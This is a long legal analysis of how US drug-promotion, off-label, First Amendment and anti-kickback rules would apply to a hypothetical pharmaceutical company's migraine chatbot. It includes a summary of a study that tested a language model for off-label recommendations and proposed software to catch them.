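The maker could instead have the chatbot name the drug without saying what it is for, since the FDA exempts this kind of "reminder" promotion from the duty to disclose risks. An example is "You could ask your doctor about Drug A." But a user who has just asked a migraine chatbot what to take would understand that Drug A is meant for migraine, so the exemption probably wouldn't apply.

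Neither sample reply mentions the generics. Fair balance concerns a drug's own benefits and risks, and generally doesn't require a company to tell people about other medicines. So the balanced reply could satisfy the rule and still steer the user toward Drug A.

### What changes when the user asks the questions

Suppose the user then asks "How fast does it work?" and "Can I get it online?" but never asks about side effects. The company might argue that its chatbot simply answered her questions. A good reply is the FDA's point, in its 2009 draft, that people expect drug advertisements to include the important risks, and that many believe the agency checks advertisements before they appear. If an advertisement omits a risk, they have no reason to suspect that it exists. Chatbot users may have different expectations, because they are used to getting an answer to the question they typed and little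 else. It would be worth testing whether they do, which nobody seems to have done.

Developers also like short answers. Abedu and colleagues' Canadian bot, for instance, had an instruction to keep its replies short. A language model with such an instruction may well leave out the warning before it leaves out the answer. But the FDA holds that some important risks belong in every promotional piece, whatever its length. OPDP has taken a similar position on approved uses in Facebook advertisements, another short format. *FDA continues its crackdown on drug advertising with three untitled letters*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, describes OPDP's objection to advertisements for the lymphoma drug Adcetris that suggested a general use in T-cell lymphoma without specifying the subtypes the FDA had approved it for.

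Users may also leave before the chatbot gets to the risks. If 30% of the remaining users left after each answer, only 34% would see the fourth (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343). If the chatbot praised Drug A in its first answer and didn't mention the blood pressure risk until its fourth, about two-thirds of users would see the benefit without the risk. Even if only 10% left each time, 27% would miss the warning. These rates are invented, but a company could calculate the real ones from its logs.

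People also abandon brochures halfway through, and the FDA's answer is to put the risks near the benefits. It gives the example of a seven-page sales aid with six pages of colourful claims, three of which have a footnote referring readers to "Important Information on page 7". The agency considers this inadequate. A chatbot that ended each answer with "Ask me about side effects" would do much the same thing.

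Unlike a brochure, a chatbot lets the user describe herself. If she has already mentioned high blood pressure, the chatbot can begin by telling her that Drug A may raise it. The FDA considers risks to a particular group especially material when a company promotes a drug's benefits to that group, and gives the example of a website about a drug's benefits for postmenopausal women. Applying this to a single user is a reasonable inference. It would also make the standard stricter, because a reply adequate for most users could mislead someone who had just told the chatbot about her blood pressure.

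### One answer, one conversation or all of them

The FDA hasn't specified in its published guidance what counts as a single piece of promotion in a chat. The agency could judge balance in each answer, in each conversation, or across all the chatbot's conversations.

Judging each answer on its own has the clearest support in the regulation. If omitting a risk would make one part of an advertisement misleading, the company must mention the risk in that part. The warning may be concise if every page refers prominently to a fuller discussion elsewhere in the advertisement. Treating each answer as a part is an inference. On that reading, every answer that claimed a benefit for Drug A would need a few words about blood pressure and an obvious link to the fuller discussion. The drawback is that users who see the warning repeatedly may stop reading it.

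Judging the whole conversation fits the idea of net impression. If the chatbot gave a clear warning when it first recommended Drug A, it could then answer "How fast does it work?" without repeating the warning. But since the company can't know when the user will leave, it would have to put the warning in the first answer that claimed a benefit. Judging each answer separately would also require a warning there, so the two readings differ only on later answers.

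The texts offer little support for judging balance by an average across all conversations. Even if 98% of the answers recommending Drug A included the blood pressure warning, 2,000 out of every 100,000 would omit it. A drug is misbranded if its labeling is misleading in any respect, and a balanced brochure in one clinic doesn't excuse an unbalanced one in another. The rate would still help the FDA decide which chatbots to investigate and help the company find out whether its safeguards work.

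A company can include a risk warning in close to 100% of the answers that name its drug by using ordinary software, instead of the language model, to add it. The software checks each answer for the drug's name and inserts a fixed warning when it finds it. The warning shouldn't look like a footer, or users will treat it as fine print, and it can't correct an answer that exaggerates the drug's benefits. But lawyers can approve the warning in advance, and the company can give the FDA the exact wording.

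### Submitting answers that nobody has written yet

A company must send the FDA all its advertisements and promotional labeling for a drug when it first publishes them, along with Form FDA 2253. OPDP enforces this requirement. In a letter about a webpage for the drug Lucemyra, it noted that BioCorRx had not submitted the page when it first appeared, according to Covington & Burling.

If every new answer that promotes Drug A is a new piece of labeling, the company would have to file each one at the moment the user reads it. Companies could not comply with this literal reading for medicines approved under the FDA's accelerated-approval programme, which can approve drugs for serious conditions on earlier evidence. According to the FDA's *Submitting Biologics Advertising Promotional Labeling*, once 120 days have passed since approval, the maker must submit promotional material at least 30 days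 before using it, but a generative chatbot writes its answer only after somebody asks a question.

The FDA faced a milder version of this problem with social media. Its 2014 draft guidance on interactive promotion proposed letting companies file a monthly list of the public sites where they take part in live discussions, without copying every comment. In a later question-and-answer presentation, the FDA (2019) referred companies to that draft for how to file such lists electronically. A list makes sense for a public forum because a reviewer can visit it and read what the company wrote. A reviewer who visited the Drug A chatbot would see only her own conversation. Private chats are arguably more like sites that restrict access, for which the 2014 draft asks companies to submit the content itself.

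There are several other things that a company could submit.

| Submission | What a reviewer could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts | The exact wording, in advance | Covers only scripted bots and fixed passages, such as a standard warning |
| System prompt and source documents | What the company told the model to do and what it gave the model to read | The model may not follow its instructions |
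| Sample answers to set questions | How the chatbot handles common questions | The company may choose easy questions, and the answers may change with the next model |
| Logs of real conversations | What users saw | The reviewer sees problems only after they have happened, and the logs contain health information |

Logs are the best evidence of balance, and a reviewer wouldn't need to read them all. If she read 300 randomly chosen answers promoting Drug A and found the blood-pressure warning in every one, she could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% lacked it. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one answer in 1,000 lacked the warning, she would need to read about 3,000 randomly chosen answers and find it in all of them.

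The FDA doesn't appear to have endorsed any of these methods for a generative chatbot. Its 2023 draft on software treats a changed logo as a reason for a new submission, which suggests that the agency was thinking of screens that stay the same between versions. It might work for a company to file the system prompt, the fixed warnings and a set of sample answers at launch, file new samples whenever the model changes, and keep logs for the FDA to inspect. The company could ask OPDP for its opinion first.

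### Enforcement since September 2025

OPDP sent very few letters before the government began its campaign against misleading drug advertising. The FDA's *Untitled Letters* lists three in 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. On 9 September 2025, HHS and FDA announced thousands of letters warning companies to remove misleading advertisements, and about 100 "cease-and-desist" letters.

The second figure is less dramatic than it sounds. The cease-and-desist letters were a mixture of ordinary warning letters and untitled letters, and some went to telehealth companies and compounding pharmacies, which make up medicines themselves. Manatt's *FDA Releases Enforcement Letters Related to DTC Advertising* also points out that the FDA sent them in the name of the director of its drug centre, whereas OPDP had traditionally signed such letters. (DTC stands for direct-to-consumer.)

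The trade publication DTC Perspectives counted 27 untitled letters about television advertisements that day in its *Latest News*. Three months later, nine of the brands had stopped all television advertising. The publication also reported that most of the campaigns needed only small changes and that spending on consumer drug advertising was at a record high. The letters seem to have led companies to change particular advertisements but not to advertise less.

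The faster pace continued in 2026. OPDP posted nine untitled letters and one warning letter in the first quarter, according to Covington & Burling, and ten more untitled letters in the second. Two more in July brought the year's total of untitled letters to 21. In March, Sidley had projected more than 50 by December, but the pace through July works out to about 36 a year. Levy and Koblitz (2026), in *OPDP Issues Its 20th and 21st Untitled Letters for 2026 (yawn)*, suspected that the July letters were "filler" to meet internal quotas. One July letter concerned claims about a cystic fibrosis drug's convenience.

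The FDA's list includes letters about the migraine drugs Nurtec and Emgality in 2021, Ubrelvy in 2024 and Qulipta in September 2025. The 2026 letters described here concern printed and online material with fixed content, such as brochures, webpages and videos. The FDA has announced that it already uses AI to find and review drug advertisements, according to Covington's *FDA and HHS Announce New Measures to Curb Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertising* (2025). Software can scan a webpage, but a chatbot shows nothing until someone asks it a question, so the agency would have to question it and save the answers.

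### Planned changes to the rules

The FDA also wants to end the "adequate provision" option for broadcast advertisements. A company that advertises on television or radio must state the drug's major risks, but it can leave out the brief summary if it gives people adequate ways to get the approved label elsewhere, such as a website or a free telephone number. Without that option, it would have to include the summary in the advertisement.

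The change is still only a plan. In July, Levy and Wasserstein's *Coming Soon* (2026) reported that the government's regulatory agenda lists a proposed rule, "Transparency in Direct-to-Consumer Advertising", for December 2026. RAPS's *Experts* notes that the FDA doesn't always keep to such dates. Only an abstract was public in July, according to EMARKETER's *Trump agenda pushes for full safety disclosures in drug ads*. The FDA will have to publish the proposal and consider comments before it can issue a final rule. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026) said that the industry considers a full summary inside a broadcast advertisement commercially unworkable in most cases.

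The planned rule shouldn't affect the Drug A chatbot directly, because a typed chatbot isn't a broadcast and its promotional answers would probably be labeling. But News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, states in *FDA Announces Proposed Rule on Direct-to-Consumer Advertising* that companies also use the exemption for digital advertisements. The FDA could draft the rule broadly enough to cover those. The regulation also groups telephone messages with radio and television. If the company offered a voice version of its chatbot by telephone and the FDA treated the answers as advertising, the chatbot might have to read out the whole summary.

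In its budget request for fiscal year 2027, published in April 2026, the FDA asked Congress for the power to treat a drug as misbranded if a consumer advertisement lacks fair balance. Accounts of the proposed wording differ on whether a lack of balance would be enough on its own. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *FDA's Legislative Request on Rx and Compounded Drug Advertising* quotes a test that joins the lack of balance to a second condition with "and", while National Law Review's *What to Watch* (2026) has "or".

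The request has no legal force unless Congress acts on it. The coalition, an industry group, reports that appropriators rejected many of the same budget changes the year before and expects little progress without strong bipartisan support. Axios' *Drug ads face new scrutiny at FDA and on Hill* (2026) predicts industry resistance and possible free-speech problems. A critic writing for the Yale Journal on Regulation urged Congress to reject the fair-balance proposal, arguing that it would restrict truthful advertising about FDA-approved drugs, which the critic considers the most rigorously tested products in the world.

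Even if Congress agreed, the new power might not cover most drug-company chatbots. According to the accounts, it would apply to "advertisements", but the FDA's draft guidance classes software output as labeling. For it to do so, Congress would have to define advertisements to include a sponsor's chatbot, or the FDA would have to change its classification. The FDA would need neither change to act against the unbalanced reply above, because that reply already omits a material risk.

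## Questions about unapproved uses

Fair balance governs how a company promotes a use that the FDA has approved. The third user of the Drug A chatbot asks about an unapproved use: "Can I take Drug A daily to prevent attacks?" A doctor could legally say yes and prescribe it, but the maker of Drug A may not promote daily use, however carefully it balances the benefits and risks.

### Why doctors may and companies may not

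The FDA decides which medicines companies can sell and for which uses, but largely leaves treatment decisions to doctors. Once it has approved a drug for one use, doctors can generally prescribe it for others, known as off-label uses, and the agency accepts that some of these are the recognised standard of care. Up to a fifth of prescriptions are off-label, according to an estimate cited in *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion in generative AI models* (Lopez-Martinez, 2024). Adding a use to the label can be slow and expensive, and the maker of a cheap generic may never earn the money back, so some sensible uses are never added.

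Companies face a stricter rule because evidence that a drug works for one use doesn't show that it is safe or effective for another. A medicine that relieves a migraine attack can cause more headaches in someone who takes it every day. If a company could advertise Drug A for prevention without FDA review, it would also have little reason to pay for prevention trials.

The law connects a company's words to its drug through the drug's "intended use". Companies may not ship a drug across state lines for an intended use that the FDA hasn't approved. King & Spalding's *FDA Finalizes Intended Use Regulations* reproduces the regulation, which defines intended use as the "objective intent of the persons legally responsible for the labeling". If the Drug A chatbot encourages daily use, the government can offer its answers as evidence that the company intends the drug for prevention. Because the approved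 label gives directions only for treating attacks, the drug would then lack adequate directions for one of its intended uses, which would make it misbranded.

"Objective" intent means that a court looks at what the company did as well as what it claims to have wanted. In the Federal Register (2021), the FDA explained that any relevant evidence of intent can count. It cited a case in which people sold balloons of laughing gas in the car park at a rock concert, where the setting made the purpose obvious without a label. In another case, a shop sold synthetic marijuana marked "not for human consumption", and a jury convicted the defendants anyway. A disclaimer that the FDA hasn't approved Drug A for prevention would therefore do little to protect a company whose chatbot then recommended it for prevention.

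The company's chat logs might show that thousands of users ask about daily use. Sidley Austin's *Four Ways FDA's New Intended Use Regulations Affect Drug and Medical Device Companies* (2021) reports that the FDA removed an older passage on knowledge from the regulation. A company's knowledge that doctors prescribe its drug off-label no longer proves intent by itself. Washington Legal Foundation's *The FDA's Intended Use Regulations Should Not Restrict Actions to Meet Market Demand for Off-Label Use* (2022) points out that the FDA may still consider that knowledge together with other evidence. It is probably harmless for the company to know that users ask about daily use, but it would look much worse if the company knew the chatbot kept saying yes and did nothing about it. A single bad answer that the system prompt forbade would be weak evidence of intent, though the FDA could still object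 to it as misleading labeling.

### The 2011 draft on unsolicited requests

Companies often know more about their drugs than anyone else, including about off-label uses, and the FDA doesn't want them to stay silent when someone asks. *Responding to Unsolicited Requests for Off-Label Information About Prescription Drugs and Medical Devices* (2011), a draft FDA guidance, sets out the conditions for answering. An unsolicited request comes from someone "completely independent" of the company. If the company prompted the request "in any way", the FDA considers it solicited and may treat it as evidence that the company intends the drug for that off-label use.

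The FDA's examples of solicited requests are broad. A sales representative solicits a request by mentioning an off-label use and inviting the doctor to ask for more. A company does so by printing "Coming Soon, a new use for Product X" on an exhibition stand, or by choosing a telephone number that spells out a word hinting at off-label information. A company that asks patients to post videos about its product can also be soliciting requests if a video describes an off-label use and viewers then ask about it.

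When the request is unsolicited and private, the FDA recommends that the company do the following:

- Reply only to the person who asked, and only to the question asked. If the question is broad, staff should narrow it first.
- Have medical or scientific staff prepare the answer, with no input from sales or marketing.
- Include evidence against the use as well as for it, and send complete copies of articles instead of relying on the company's own summaries.
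- Enclose the approved label, a list of references, the important safety information, and prominent statements of what the FDA has approved and that it hasn't approved this use.
- Keep a record of who asked, what the company sent and any follow-up questions.

If a company follows all these recommendations, the FDA does not intend to use its answer as evidence of a new intended use, and doesn't expect the answer to carry the disclosures required in promotion. Departing from the recommendations isn't illegal in itself, but the company loses this assurance.

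The FDA wants companies to be much briefer when someone asks in public, for example on a discussion board. The company should reply only if the question names its product, so it could answer "Can Drug X be used for Condition Y?" but not "What drug can be used for Condition Y?" The reply should say that the use is unapproved, link to the label and give contact details for the medical department, which can then answer privately. One reason is that a detailed public answer would reach people who never asked about the off-label use, and might promote it to them. The other is that a post can stay online for years after new risks are discovered.

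In February 2026, more than 14 years after publication, the FDA's website still marked the document as a draft, "Not for implementation". Companies follow it anyway, and the American chapter of Chambers' *Pharmaceutical Advertising 2026* (2026), by lawyers at King & Spalding, presents it as the FDA's working position. The policy goes back to a 1982 FDA letter to industry.

### Whether a question typed into a chatbot is unsolicited

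The argument for treating the question as unsolicited is that the user asked it in her own words, named both the drug and the use herself, and did so in a conversation nobody else can see. The FDA's draft expressly covers private questions that people send through a company's own website. If she had emailed the same sentence unprompted to the company's medical-information staff, it would clearly have been an unsolicited request, and it seems arbitrary to treat it differently because she typed it into a chat window.

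The argument against treating her request as unsolicited is that the company built and advertised the chat window and may have led her to ask. A suggested-question button reading "Can Drug A prevent migraine?" would clearly make the request solicited. An advertisement inviting people to "ask anything about Drug A" is a less clear case, because it doesn't mention an off-label use but does suggest that the chatbot will discuss one. The chatbot may also have introduced her to Drug A by recommending it when she asked what she could take, and that recommendation would have led to her next question.

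Read literally, "in any way" means that a company can prompt an off-label question just by accurately describing the limits of the approved use. For example, the balanced answer to "What can I take?" tells the user that Drug A treats attacks but doesn't prevent them. Some users will then ask whether they could take it daily to prevent attacks anyway. The FDA seems unlikely to hold this against a company, but the draft contains no exception for it.

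The closest example in the draft is a company website where visitors choose diseases from a menu and read prepared answers, some of them about off-label uses. The FDA considers those requests solicited. It also considers requests made through a search box solicited if the answers go beyond what the visitor requested. This suggests that a search box returning only what the visitor asked for might be acceptable, and so might a chatbot that answers only the question. But language models often add related information that nobody requested. If a user asked how to store Drug A and the chatbot added that some people take it daily, the answer would go beyond the request, as in the FDA's search box example.

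The case that a user asked about an unapproved use unprompted is strongest when she arrives from a search engine and types the question as her first message. The company would need logs showing how she arrived, what she typed first and which buttons she saw.

Even then, the Drug A chatbot could hardly give an answer the FDA permits. It could attach complete articles and ask for the user's name, though many people would rather not give a drug company their name along with their medical history. A bigger obstacle is that medical staff are supposed to prepare the answer, but a language model wrote this one. The company could argue that its medical department chose the documents and wrote the instructions. That argument is reasonable for a chatbot the department controls, but much weaker for a public migraine chatbot that also recommends Drug A, because the FDA doesn't want companies to send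 off-label information with promotional material. A separate medical-information chatbot, run by medical staff and with no links to a prescriber, would come closer to meeting the FDA's conditions.

### The 2025 guidance covers health professionals only

*Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers*, a newer FDA policy issued as final guidance in January 2025, describes the off-label information companies may send to health professionals without being asked. The material must include a published source, such as a journal article, a clinical guideline or a textbook, and the company may add its own presentation of that source. If a company follows the recommendations, the FDA does not intend to treat the communication on its own as evidence of a new intended use.

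Latham & Watkins' *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communications of Scientific Information on Unapproved Uses* (2025) describes several ways the final guidance is looser than the 2023 draft. The FDA no longer requires studies to be "clinically relevant", only scientifically sound, and it allows early-stage data if they meet that standard. It still excludes celebrity endorsements, jingles and emotional appeals unrelated to the science. It also excludes links that assume the drug works, such as "Click here to start improving your patients' lives today".

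The guidance is final in name, but in March 2026 the FDA's website still carried the notice that it was "not for current implementation". The White House's budget office had not yet decided on the paperwork the recommendations involve.

None of this covers the Drug A chatbot, because the policy applies only to professionals who prescribe or administer medicines to individual patients. It is limited to them because the FDA expects readers to judge a study's strengths and weaknesses and decide whether it applies to a particular patient, which most patients can't do. The FDA adds that it expresses no view on communications with other audiences, and that it won't necessarily use a communication as evidence of intent just because the policy doesn't cover it. So the guidance doesn't forbid a chatbot from discussing off-label studies with patients, but it gives the company no protection if the chatbot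 does. A company could build a version for doctors that checked their credentials, but a tick box marked "I am a health professional" would be a weak check.

### Four replies to the question about daily use

Suppose the maker of Drug A has run two trials of daily use. Patients had fewer attacks in one trial but not in the other, where several developed high blood pressure. The chatbot could reply to the third user in any of these ways.

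| Reply | Legal risk to the maker | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't discuss unapproved uses." | Very low | She gets no warning and may take Drug A daily anyway |
| "The FDA has approved Drug A to treat attacks, not to prevent them. Here is the label." | Low | She doesn't learn what the trials found, and has to find any warnings in a long document |
| "Our medical-information staff can answer that. Here is their number." | Low, unless the chatbot encouraged the question | She has to wait, and may not call |
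| A summary of the two trials | High | She gets the most information but may act on it without seeing a doctor |

Refusing to answer is less safe for the patient than it seems. If she already has Drug A at home, she can start daily use tonight, which could give her medication-overuse headache. The most helpful thing the chatbot could write is a warning not to take it every day.

That sentence would add little legal risk. In a 2021 Federal Register notice, the FDA said it would not consider some information relevant to intended use, such as specific safety warnings that a company sends to health professionals to protect patients who receive its drug off-label. The example doesn't mention warnings to patients, but the same reason applies to them. It would be hard to find promotion of daily use in "Don't take Drug A every day, because it can give you more headaches and raise your blood pressure."

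Referring the user to medical-information staff is similar to what the FDA recommends for public questions, but the wording of the referral matters. One of the agency's examples of solicitation is promotional material that mentions more than 50 trials "in a broad range of conditions and patients" and gives a number to call. A chatbot that replied "We have new data on prevention, call us to find out more" would be soliciting questions in the same way.

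The trial summary carries the most risk, even if every word is accurate. Lawyers writing for Chambers say that consumer promotion discussing uses inconsistent with the label counts as unlawful off-label promotion. The company could try to rely on the 2011 draft, but a summary without the full articles doesn't meet the draft's recommendations. The model might also leave out the unfavourable trial, particularly if the software ranked the favourable one higher. Still, withholding the summary would disadvantage some patients, because someone whose other preventive treatments have failed could take the two articles to a neurologist and have a useful conversation.

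A sensible answer would state the approved use, warn against daily use, mention that other medicines exist to prevent migraine, and tell the user to see a doctor about them. It would leave out only the trial results, but it could end with the medical-information number so that users who want them can ask staff to send them privately.

### Software that catches off-label answers

A company also has to make the model keep to whichever reply the company chooses. Lopez-Martinez, a researcher at Amazon, proposed a four-step method that uses separate software to check each answer before the user sees it.

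1. The software corrects the spelling in the user's question.
2. Two language models trained on biomedical text pick out the names of drugs and diseases in the answer.
3. The software matches those names to FDALabel, the FDA's database of more than 147,000 product labels, by comparing numerical representations of their meaning.
4. If the answer mentions a disease that isn't among the drug's approved uses, another model decides whether the answer recommends the drug for it. If so, the software flags the answer.

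The last step is there because an answer can mention an off-label use without recommending it, as a warning does.

Lopez-Martinez tested the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in 2024, in the role of a shopping assistant. He combined each of 143 known off-label uses of 35 products with 100 question templates to produce 14,300 questions. The model received each question with a picture of the product's label. The software flagged 15.4% of the answers, covering 33 of the 35 products. Examples included lorazepam, an anxiety drug, for insomnia, and the antipsychotic quetiapine for anxiety. Every question concerned an off-label use, so the rate in ordinary conversations would probably be much lower. Newer models may behave differently.

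People then labelled a random sample of 2,000 answers to check the software. About 86% of its flags were correct, and it caught about 80% of the answers it should have caught. These errors roughly cancel out in the total, and the true rate works out to about 16.4% (0.154 × 0.8575 ÷ 0.8047). But if a company used the software as a filter, about 195 of every 1,000 answers that recommended an off-label use would still reach a user.

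The filter would probably miss a "yes" to the third user, because it looks for diseases that are missing from the label, and migraine is on Drug A's label. Daily use is off-label because of its purpose and dosing schedule, and Lopez-Martinez notes that his method doesn't detect off-label use involving dosage, age, gender or contraindications. A company with only one drug could do better with a narrower check, in which it writes out the approved use in full, including "once attacks begin" and "in adults", and has a second model compare every answer with that text.

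Some later systems instead tie answers to chosen sources. Abedu and colleagues' Canadian bot uses the product monograph, and Pfizer's Health Answers uses source checks. These measures should reduce the number of uses that a model invents, but they wouldn't necessarily stop an accurate summary of a prevention trial, which would match its source and still be off-label.

### Caronia, Amarin and speech to patients

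The strongest challenge to the rules on off-label promotion comes from the First Amendment, and federal courts in New York have twice sided with the drug industry. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the conviction of a sales representative who had promoted a drug to doctors for unapproved uses. In a passage that Latham & Watkins quote, the court concluded that the government cannot prosecute companies or their representatives for "speech promoting the lawful, off-label use of an FDA-approved drug".

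*Amarin Pharma v. FDA* (2015) went further. Amarin wanted to tell doctors the results of a study of an unapproved use of its drug, and the FDA argued that it could base a misbranding case on such statements. A district judge held that truthful and non-misleading speech promoting an off-label use cannot be the act that a misbranding charge is based on. Latham & Watkins, which advises drug companies and calls the FDA's earlier approach unconstitutional, says federal enforcement focused less on off-label promotion after the two decisions.

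The FDA answers that it uses speech as evidence of intent and doesn't punish the speech itself. The law often treats intent this way. For example, a glass pipe can be legal or illegal depending on what the seller intends it for, and the seller's words can prove that intent. The agency's best support is a footnote in *Polansky v. Pfizer* (2016), where the Second Circuit wrote that *Caronia* had left this theory open. The FDA also points out that *Amarin* was only a district court's decision on a preliminary injunction. These are good reasons not to read *Amarin* as settled law. But the FDA's distinction is very weak when a company has only shipped an approved drug and made true statements about it, because those statements alone then determine whether the sale is legal.

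Both decisions protect only truthful speech, and a company can't promise that every answer from a generative chatbot will be truthful. Amarin could show a judge the statements it wanted to make, but the maker of Drug A could show only sample answers, and the next user might get an answer that left out the unfavourable trial.

Chatbots also reach a different audience from sales representatives. A doctor who hears about an off-label use from a representative can check the claim before deciding whether to prescribe, but a patient who hears about it from a chatbot and already has the tablets can change how she takes them without asking anyone. *Caronia* concerned the promotion of off-label use, which is lawful largely because a doctor may choose it. A court could reasonably find that the government has more reason to regulate speech that bypasses the doctor.

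Companies can reasonably reply that the Supreme Court held in *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002) that the government generally shouldn't suppress truthful information just because people might make bad decisions with it. The FDA accepts that patients as well as doctors may want information about unapproved uses, but responds that its rules have other purposes, such as getting companies to run proper trials before they sell a drug for a new use. That purpose doesn't depend on the audience, so it supports restrictions on speech to patients about as well as restrictions on speech to doctors.

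It is also debatable whether an answer that nobody at the company wrote or read is the company's speech. The maker of Drug A could claim the answer as its own in order to invoke the First Amendment, but doing so would strengthen the case that the answer shows what the company intends. The company could instead disown the answer as something the software made up. That would weaken the evidence of intent, but the company would also give up much of its claim to be the speaker whose rights are at stake.

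## United States rules on kickbacks, consumer protection, devices and side-effect reports

The FDA's promotion rules apply only when a chatbot promotes a particular drug. Other American laws can apply to a chatbot that never names a drug, because they depend on who paid whom, what the company promised its users, or what the software is for. Side-effect reporting rules apply when a patient mentions a side effect, whether or not the chatbot was promoting anything.

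### Kickbacks

Suppose the Drug A chatbot never mentions Drug A. It tells the user with eye pain that she may have migraine and shows her a button labeled "Talk to a clinician today", which opens the website of a telehealth firm that the maker of Drug A pays. None of this is usually considered drug promotion, but the maker's payment to the firm could still be a crime.

The federal Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a felony to knowingly and willfully offer, pay, ask for or accept anything of value in return for ordering or recommending something that a federal health programme pays for, or referring patients for it. The main programmes are Medicare, which mostly insures people over 65, and Medicaid, for people with low incomes. According to the *Special Advisory Bulletin* (2026) from the health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), courts have applied the statute to any arrangement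 in which one purpose of the payment is to induce such referrals. The maker of Drug A therefore couldn't defend its fee just by showing that the fee also bought a real service. The maximum penalty is a $100,000 fine and ten years in prison. A conviction also leads to exclusion from the federal programmes, which most drug companies would fear more than the fine.

The statute generally doesn't apply to sales to people who are uninsured or have only commercial insurance. This excludes many of the chatbot's users, since many people with migraine are of working age. But the statute does apply if Medicare or Medicaid might pay for the drug, even if the patient pays for the telehealth visit herself.

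#### The Senate inquiry into PfizerForAll and LillyDirect

Pfizer and Eli Lilly run portals that describe their medicines and link patients to telehealth firms. In October 2024, four senators wrote to Pfizer's chief executive about its portal, PfizerForAll (Office of Senator Dick Durbin, 2024). They asked whether Pfizer paid bonuses for prescriptions, whether clinicians knew that Pfizer had sent them a patient, and how many patients received a Pfizer drug, a rival brand, a generic or nothing. They sent Lilly a similar letter about LillyDirect, and in March 2025 Senator Durbin wrote to five telehealth companies.

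*Big Pharma's New Sales Scheme* (Durbin, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports on patients who came through Lilly's and Pfizer's portals. The table shows its figures, which cover July to December 2024 for Lilly and late August 2024 to early January 2025 for Pfizer.

| Portal and telehealth firm | Patients seen | Patients prescribed any medicine | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LillyDirect, Form Health (obesity) | 3,759 | 2,724 | 72% |
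| LillyDirect, 9amHealth (obesity and diabetes) | 620 | 512 | 83% |
| LillyDirect, Cove (migraine) | 15 | 15 | 100% |
| PfizerForAll, UpScriptHealth | 325 | 277 | 85% |

These numbers are not conclusive, because they count prescriptions for any medicine, including generics and rival brands, and Cove's 100% is based on 15 people. Among all of 9amHealth's patients, 61% received no prescription, compared with 17% of those Lilly sent. The gap is large, but people who arrive from a drug company's website have often already decided that they want a drug.

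Form Health reported that 66% of its prescriptions to all patients were for Lilly medicines. At 9amHealth, clinicians prescribed a Lilly drug to 18% of all patients and another company's brand to 3%. Lilly makes one of the two leading weight-loss injections, so it would have a large share of prescriptions at an obesity clinic anyway. Chad Ellimoottil, a telehealth researcher quoted in Ovalle's *Drugmaker telehealth deals risk unnecessary prescribing, Senate probe finds*, said it was hard to draw conclusions without the underlying data.

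The senators' findings about how the visits worked are more troubling. Cove let patients pick a medicine before they consulted anyone, and Populus, Pfizer's earlier partner for Nurtec, asked patients on its intake form which medicine they wanted. Populus also told its clinicians when a patient had come from the Nurtec website. UpScriptHealth advertised for clinicians who could complete six to ten visits an hour. It also gave Pfizer the names of the treating clinicians. Pfizer's sales representatives could in theory use those names to decide whom to visit, though the senators did not show that they had.

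Lilly's contracts with its three partners totalled $942,500. One telehealth company charged its clients, including Pfizer, between $510,000 and $2.45 million over the life of a contract. All the companies said that Pfizer and Lilly paid no per-prescription bonuses and did not contract for a set number of prescriptions. In statements to Ovalle, Pfizer said its arrangements leave clinicians free to make their own decisions, and Lilly said the senators had mischaracterised its portal. 9amHealth also objected to the senators' account, noting that 61% of its patients receive no prescription.

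#### Why a flat fee may not be enough

Paying a flat fee avoids the most obvious violation, which is paying for each prescription. In *Partnerships between Pharmaceutical and Telehealth Companies*, Fuse Brown, Wouters and Mehrotra still suspect that many of these partnerships break the law. (One of the three has received consulting fees from a drug company for advice on telehealth partnerships.) Prosecutors would have to prove that the company meant the fee to induce or reward referrals. Their case would be stronger if they showed that clinicians prescribed more of the partner's drugs than they would have otherwise, or skipped checks that good care requires.

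Fuse Brown and colleagues also point out that value can flow the other way, for example when a drug company sends a telehealth firm patients in exchange for advertising. UpScript charged PfizerForAll patients $35 a visit. If the Drug A chatbot sent such a firm 10,000 paying patients at that price, the firm would collect $350,000 in visit fees even if the drug company paid it nothing.

The inspector general has not settled the matter. Its January 2026 bulletin sets out when a drug company can safely sell medicines directly to Medicare patients who pay cash. One condition is a prescription from an "independent, third-party prescriber". In a letter published two days later (Office of Senator Dick Durbin, 2026), senators doubted that clinicians at the companies' chosen telehealth firms would qualify. The bulletin doesn't cover payments to telehealth firms or marketers. In a separate notice, *Medicare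 and State Health Care Programs*, HHS OIG asked the public whether these sales programmes need new exemptions from the kickback rules.

The bulletin does identify one risk that applies directly to a chatbot. A company might sell its drug to a Medicare patient at a low cash price, expecting Medicare to pay for it later, which the inspector general calls seeding. If the Drug A chatbot guided a 70-year-old to a discounted first pack and then reminded her to check whether her Medicare plan covered the next one, the arrangement would look a lot like seeding.

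#### When a chatbot makes the referral

A court would probably treat an ordinary web page with a link to a clinician as advertising, and in April 2025 a federal appeals court made it harder to prosecute people who pay for advertising. In *United States v. Mark Sorensen* (Judge Hamilton, 2025), the court overturned the conviction of a man whose company supplied orthopaedic braces. Marketing firms advertised the braces, collected details from interested patients and faxed filled-in but unsigned prescriptions to the patients' doctors. The firms' pay depended on how many leads they produced. The court considered this legal because the doctors made their own decisions, and declined 80% of the orders from the firm that generated most of the business.

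The court contrasted this with an earlier case about a pacemaker salesman who was paid to choose a monitoring service for patients. No doctor had overruled his choices in fourteen years. The question is whether the paid person has so much influence that the doctor's choice of care becomes a formality. At the hearing, the judges asked whether it would have mattered if every doctor had signed the forms for braces, but declined to set a fixed threshold.

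A chatbot could come closer to the pacemaker case than a web page does. It can question the user about her headaches, suggest migraine, fill in the telehealth firm's form and send the clinician a summary that ends "Patient would like Drug A." A clinician with only six minutes for the case may just approve the request. If clinicians approved nearly all of these requests, prosecutors could argue that the chatbot had in effect made the decision. The company would have a good reply if the chatbot had first screened out people with high blood pressure or no sign of migraine, because careful clinicians should then approve most of the rest.

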